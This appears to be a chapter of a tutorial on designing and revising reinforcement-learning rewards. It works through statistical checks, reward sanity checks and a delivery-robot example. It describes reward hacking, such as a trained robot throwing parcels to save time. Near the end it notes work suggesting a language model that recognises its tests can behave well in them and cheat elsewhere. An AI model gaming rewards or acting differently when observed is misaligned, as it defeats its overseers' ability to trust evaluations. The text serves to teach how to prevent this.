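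When a reward gives too little guidance, the problem is usually easy to notice because the success rate stays near zero. It can be harder to notice that a reward omits something the owner cares about. If the delivery robot's reward omits the condition of the parcels, the robot may learn quickly and deliver on time but break things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes how bad such an omission can become under strong optimisation. A designer can therefore leave out a progress bonus until training stalls, but should not wait for a similar signal before adding a term for something the owner cares about.

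## How to decide whether a reward needs another part

When an agent fails, its designer can nearly always think of a reward term that would have discouraged the failure. That alone is a poor reason to add the term. The failure may come from the environment, the test or plain luck, and the new term may cause failures of its own. A better procedure starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Choose a task metric and keep it out of training.
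2. Rule out causes outside the reward.
3. Check that the failure is larger than the noise in the measurements.
4. Choose a change that fits the failure.
5. Test the revised reward on paper.
6. Train with that one change, repeat with different random seeds, and drop the change if it doesn't help.

Safeguards against irreversible or hidden harm are an exception, and belong in the reward before anything has gone wrong.

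### A metric that training never sees

If the metric shares a fault with the reward, as when both rely on the scale in the delivery robot's tray, they will rise together and the designer will learn nothing. The metric therefore needs its own source of information, such as reports from recipients, and it needs to be measured in situations that training didn't include.

The designer should write the metric down before seeing any results, because different metrics can pick different winners, and a designer who chose afterwards could call the same training a success or a failure. When Verma compared several methods for stabilising training, one had the highest held-out accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. In another of Verma's experiments, training raised a model's accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems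 it solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three points.

Picking the best of many rewards on one metric also selects partly for luck, as Metoyer's search may have done. A second set of test situations, used only once at the end, gives a fairer estimate of how well the chosen reward works.

### Causes outside the reward

Verma's search agent did badly on questions where it had to find one fact before it could look up the next, because its limit on turns per question was too low. When Verma raised the limit to four turns, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 points. A reward bonus for searching more would not have helped, because the agent had no turns left.

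Verma also rewrote the description of the search tool in the agent's prompt and trained the agent for another 650 steps. The agent's accuracy on held-out questions improved a lot, though its training score barely changed. But when Verma later tried several wordings without any training, the best one added only about one point. Most of the earlier gain must have come from the extra training, or from training with a more accurate description.

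The test can also be at fault. One of Verma's trained models seemed to fail at grade-school maths because a limit of 512 tokens cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer. The model scored 90.5%, one point above its untrained version, when tested with its long reasoning mode switched off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a stricter rule for reading answers. A designer who trusted the first test might have added a reward for shorter reasoning.

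Two controls help catch such problems. The first is to run the untrained policy through the same test, which shows what training changed. The second, for a robot, is to have a person or a hand-written controller attempt the task under the same limits. If a skilled operator can't steer the robot to the door within two minutes, changing the reward probably won't get it there in time either.

### How large a failure has to be

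A score from a limited number of test questions is partly luck. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50% accuracy, this gives the following margins.

| Test questions | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 |
| 100 | ±9.8 |
| 500 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 |

Verma at first chose between versions of the search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. One version scored 66.7% on a trivia dataset in that test, but 55.6% with 500 questions. Verma recommends using 500 and says this is enough to detect a 5-point gap. That is slightly optimistic, because both scores contain noise. If each version answers a different set of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference in scores is about 6.2 points. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing their results question by question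 usually reduces this margin.

More test questions don't help with luck in training. Two runs with the same reward can produce different policies because they started from different random seeds. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score between such runs, a designer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

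runs of each version. In Verma's experiments $\sigma$ was about 5 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points then takes four runs of each version, 5 points takes 16, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 98. Few designers can afford 98 runs to find out whether a new term gains 2 points, and this is a good reason to work on large failures first.

A designer can also react too soon. In Verma's runs, the training reward trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps are weak evidence that learning has stalled. With GRPO, it helps to log the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If that share is close to 100% and held-out accuracy isn't rising, the model has stopped learning. If rewards still differ within most groups, the designer can wait.

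### Which change fits which failure

Once a failure has survived these checks, its pattern narrows down the choice of remedy.

| What the designer sees | What to try | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent almost never succeeds | Progress rewards or a schedule | Whether it learns when only the main term counts |
| It succeeds but neglects a side condition | A new term or a constraint | Whether an existing term covers the condition with too small a weight |
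| The reward rises while the task metric falls | A different structure, such as a gate | Which term is rising |
| The right trade-off varies with the situation | Rewards that depend on context | Whether the policy can observe the situation |

When success is rare, the designer can find out why by training the agent without the auxiliary penalties. If the agent now learns the task, the penalties were stopping it from exploring, and the designer can add them back later on a schedule. If it still fails, it needs progress rewards or an easier version of the task to start with.

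A side condition that the reward neglects needs a new term if the owner can put a number on how much a violation matters relative to the other terms. If the owner can only say how often the robot may violate it, it needs a constraint instead. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests converting every term to money where possible, and notes that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020.

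When the reward and the task metric diverge, the designer needs to see how each term changed during training. If the auxiliary terms rose while the main term fell, as in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, each term may be sound and the problem may be in adding them together, so gating the auxiliary terms on the main term may help. But if the main term rose while the task metric fell, the main term measures success incorrectly, and gating the other terms on it would make more of the reward depend on a faulty signal.

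The reward should depend on context when no single weight suits every situation. For example, a bonus for speed may be harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous in a crowded one. A designer can confirm this pattern by splitting the test results by situation before changing the reward.

### Eight checks on paper

A designer can find many of a reward's faults by working out the returns of a few imagined attempts at the task. Knox, Allievi and colleagues set out eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first five has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning. The table applies the checks to the delivery robot and includes some of the rewards its designer has tried.

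| Check | What it looks for | Example from the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 0.5 for each metre gained, with no charge for metres lost |
| Mismatched preferences | Two attempts that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | A delivery with five collisions returns −19, and staying put returns −20 |
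| Risk tolerance | How often a risky choice may fail before doing nothing returns more | A robot that hits something on every trip still does better than one that stays put |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that the reward encourages | Tipping the parcel out to empty the tray |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | The parcel's condition |
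| Redundant attributes | Two terms that charge for the same thing | Separate penalties for collisions and for repairs |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes made to help one learning algorithm | A weight that works only with PPO |
| Incomplete description | Missing details such as the discount factor or time limit | Discounting makes the shortcut better than the detour |

Seven of the eight checks need no trained policy. The check for loopholes starts from behaviour that a designer has observed, but the designer can still do the calculation on paper, by comparing the return of the suspicious attempt with the return of the same attempt without that behaviour.

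The survey covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and 13 of their rewards clearly included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers in detail, and nine gave enough information to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the others were for ordinary driving.

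For example, the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress, and its penalty for total collision damage was 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, the drive that crashed halfway returned about 501 and the parked car returned 0. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls comparing preferences this way the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

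### The crash rate that a reward tolerates

Two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, so they needed a finer test. If driving either succeeds, with probability $p$, or ends in a crash, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps. An attempt ends after 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

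- A successful crossing returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway across returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Staying put until time runs out returns −1.

Solving for $p$ gives 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The car therefore gets a higher return from driving than from waiting as long as it crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. The threshold is this low, even with a penalty of 10 and a reward of only 1, because waiting also lowers the return.

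The other reward allowed a crash on about one trip in 26. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, even this reward would allow a crash rate 2,000 times a rough estimate of the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

By the same equation, a stricter standard, under which the intersection reward favours waiting whenever the crash rate exceeds one in 10,000, would require a collision penalty of about 18,000. An untrained car would then learn never to cross, so Knox and colleagues suggest a schedule that raises the collision weight to its true value as the car improves. Some training software also clips rewards to a fixed range, so a designer who overlooks this may end up with a collision penalty only as large as the reward for a successful crossing.

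These calculations compare driving only with not driving. A car might also be able to cross safely by waiting two more seconds, and doing so may well earn more reward. The tolerated crash rate is best read as a warning about how often a car could crash and still earn more reward than by not driving.

### Scoring a reward against a person's judgments

Checking two or three attempts by hand can miss a lot. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the score that helped practitioners choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, covers many pairs of attempts that a person has judged (a trajectory is the record of one attempt). It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

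$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. Complete agreement again gives a coefficient of 1. If a reward ranks 12 of 15 pairs in the same order as the person, reverses two and ties one, the coefficient is $10/\sqrt{15 \times 14}$, or about 0.69.

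In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this number helps people tune a reward. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a pad. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip an expert chose in each pair, and the returns of both clips under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they adjusted a weight.

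Policies trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny, and each had a standard error of close to 20 points. The expert was one of the researchers, and the participants didn't have to discover which features mattered. Tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 adjustments for people who saw the coefficient and 50 for those who didn't.

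The standard Lunar Lander reward, which combines the same eight features, led to a landing on the pad every time. The participants' rewards therefore had all the terms they needed, and only the weights were wrong. Someone who saw a policy land 20% of the time could easily have added a ninth term instead of correcting the weights.

### New weights or a new term

A set of comparisons can also show that no weights will do. Suppose that $\Phi_A$ lists the totals of each feature over attempt A, such as deliveries, collisions and seconds. If a person prefers A to B, the weights $w$ must satisfy

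$$w \cdot (\Phi_A - \Phi_B) > 0$$

Each comparison adds one such condition, and a standard linear program can check whether any weights satisfy them all.

Two comparisons show that the delivery robot's reward fails this test. The robot's owner prefers a careful delivery in 40 seconds to one in 36 seconds that breaks the parcel. Both attempts have one delivery and no collisions, so the weight on time would have to reward taking longer. But the owner also prefers an intact delivery in 40 seconds to an intact one in 60, so the same weight would have to penalise taking longer. No weight can do both, so the reward needs a term for the parcel's condition. The designer can work this out without training anything.

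People contradict themselves, so a failed check on a hundred judgments may only reflect noise. In that case, it is more useful to find the weights with the best coefficient and look at the pairs they still get wrong. If those errors have something in common, such as a broken parcel, the reward needs a term for it.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use conditions like these to build a whole reward before the agent has acted. In the first of the method's two stages, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss which features could matter, keep those that the agent's observations can measure, and write a short program for each, with a plausible range of values.

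The second stage sets the weights. The method generates hypothetical attempts by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. It then looks for a pair of attempts that different weights would rank differently, considering only weights that fit all earlier answers. A person or a language model chooses the better attempt. The two attempts differ in at most two features, which keeps the question simple. For the robot, a question might be whether one collision and a delivery in 40 seconds is better than no collision and a delivery in 100. The answer rules out some of the remaining weights.

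Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well each reward agreed with a known true reward on 500 real attempts. Their rewards agreed better than those a language model wrote directly. Giving that model a very detailed description of the true reward often produced rewards no better than giving it none. The method also matched or beat approaches that learned from comparisons of real attempts.

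The tests used simulated judges, and some of the imagined attempts could never happen. The 500 real attempts came from agents that were learning from the true reward. Their training gave them no incentive to exploit loopholes in the new one, so high agreement on their attempts doesn't show that a strong agent would find none. Any test done without training a policy on the new reward covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to include, so a reward that passes still has to be tested by training a policy on it.

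### One change at a time

Each training comparison should differ in only one part of the reward, with the same algorithm, settings, amount of training and set of seeds.

The log should record each reward term separately, along with the task metric. For language models, Verma recommends also keeping the full text of each answer, whether the length limit cut it off, and which version of the reward code scored it. With these records, a designer can score old attempts under a proposed reward with almost no extra work. If the proposed reward scores known hacks above honest attempts, the designer can reject it without training on it.

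Knox recommends first writing a reward that expresses only the outcomes people want, then keeping any shaping reward separate and plotting the return with and without it. If the return with shaping rises while the return without it falls, the agent is gaining shaping reward at the expense of the task, which a plot of only the combined return would not show.

This procedure partly conflicts with the check for trial-and-error design, because it revises rewards after watching what agents do. In Knox's survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept two uses of such observations. The designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, or may correct the reward after realising that it measures the wrong outcomes. They object to changing the definition of the task so that a particular algorithm scores better. A term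 for broken parcels is clearly acceptable by this standard. A gate or weight that gets one failing algorithm to work is more doubtful, and is worth testing with a second algorithm because Booth and colleagues' rankings carried over poorly between algorithms.

A new part should stay in the reward only if it improves results by more than the noise, because an extra term always has some drawback. Designers should also recheck earlier additions from time to time. A progress reward that an untrained robot needed may do nothing for a robot that now starts from a good policy. Designers can find such parts by removing each one in turn, and by removing overlapping parts together.

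### Failures that nobody should wait to see

Under this procedure, the designer adds a part to the reward only after seeing a failure, which makes sense when failures are minor, visible and easy to undo. If the delivery robot takes a slow route, the designer can retrain it the next day. The same approach is indefensible when the failure is a broken hip, because the designer would add the safeguard only after the injury it should have prevented.

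A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a robot completes $n$ trips without injuring anyone, the 95% upper confidence bound on its injury rate is about $3/n$ per trip. After 300 clean trips, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trips, and the estimate would no longer apply once further training changed the policy.

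Hidden failures call for the same treatment. Work on reward-seeking suggests that a language model that recognises its tests can behave well in them and cheat elsewhere. A robot might wear out a floor or leave fire doors open for months before anyone connects the problem to its reward. In such cases the task metric stays high, so the usual trigger for a revision never comes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* counts a missing attribute as a flaw in the reward whether or not a policy has exploited it.

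There are good reasons not to add a weighted term for every harm a designer can imagine. The list of possible harms is endless, so the reward would be impossible to tune, and a large penalty might teach an untrained agent to do nothing. These reasons are weaker arguments against safeguards in general. A limit on speed near people can sit in the robot's controller, outside the reward, where it doesn't have to be weighed against delivery times. Much of the training can take place in simulation, where collisions injure nobody and the designer can safely wait to see failures, provided that the simulator models them properly. The designer can then reserve early safeguards for harms that are plausible and either severe or hard to detect.

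If removing a speed limit in an ablation makes no difference to 500 test trips, the limit may be useless, or the trips may not have included a situation where it mattered. A fairer test creates a dangerous situation, such as a simulated child running out from a doorway, and compares what happens with and without the limit. A safeguard that still makes no difference is a candidate for removal.

### Two revisions to the delivery robot

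The numbers in this example are illustrative. The robot starts with its original reward for deliveries, collisions and time. Its controller has limited its speed near people since before the first run. The task metric is still the share of parcels that arrive undamaged within two minutes. The designer trains five policies with different seeds and tests each on 500 trips to rooms that training didn't include. Before starting, the designer decides to accept a new part only if it raises the metric by at least 10 percentage points, since five runs per version can't reliably detect a much smaller gain.

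The metric falls from an average of 84% halfway through training to 70% by the end, while the average return rises from 5.4 to 5.7. Nearly all the parcels arrive on time, but about a quarter are broken. The scanner that detects damage works, and a person driving the same robot breaks almost nothing. Videos show the trained robot throwing parcels from the end of the corridor to save time.

No weights on the existing terms can rank a careful delivery above a throw and still favour speed, so the designer proposes a penalty for breaking the parcel. The designer first considers a penalty of 10, which would cancel the reward for delivery. Throwing and breaking a parcel in 36 seconds would then return 10 − 10 − 3.6 = −3.6, while staying put with an intact parcel would return −20. The owner would rather have an undelivered parcel than a broken one, so the penalty has to exceed 26.4, and the designer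 settles on 30.

| Version | Late or never arrived | Arrived on time but broken | Task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| With a penalty of 30 for a broken parcel | 6% | 5% | 89% |
| With a further penalty for jerky movement | 8% | 4% | 88% |

With the new penalty, five runs from scratch average 89%. If runs of the same version differ by a standard deviation of 5 points, the 19-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points. The robot has become slightly slower, as the owner would expect with careful handling. The designer keeps the penalty.

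The next proposal is a penalty for jerky movement, which might prevent the remaining breakages. It passes the checks on paper, but five more runs average 88%, with slightly fewer parcels broken and slightly more late. The margin is 7 points, so the penalty could still help, but testing for a 3-point gain would take about 44 runs of each version. The designer rejects the penalty and looks at the late trips. On most of them, the robot was standing in front of an automatic door whose sensor was too high to detect it.
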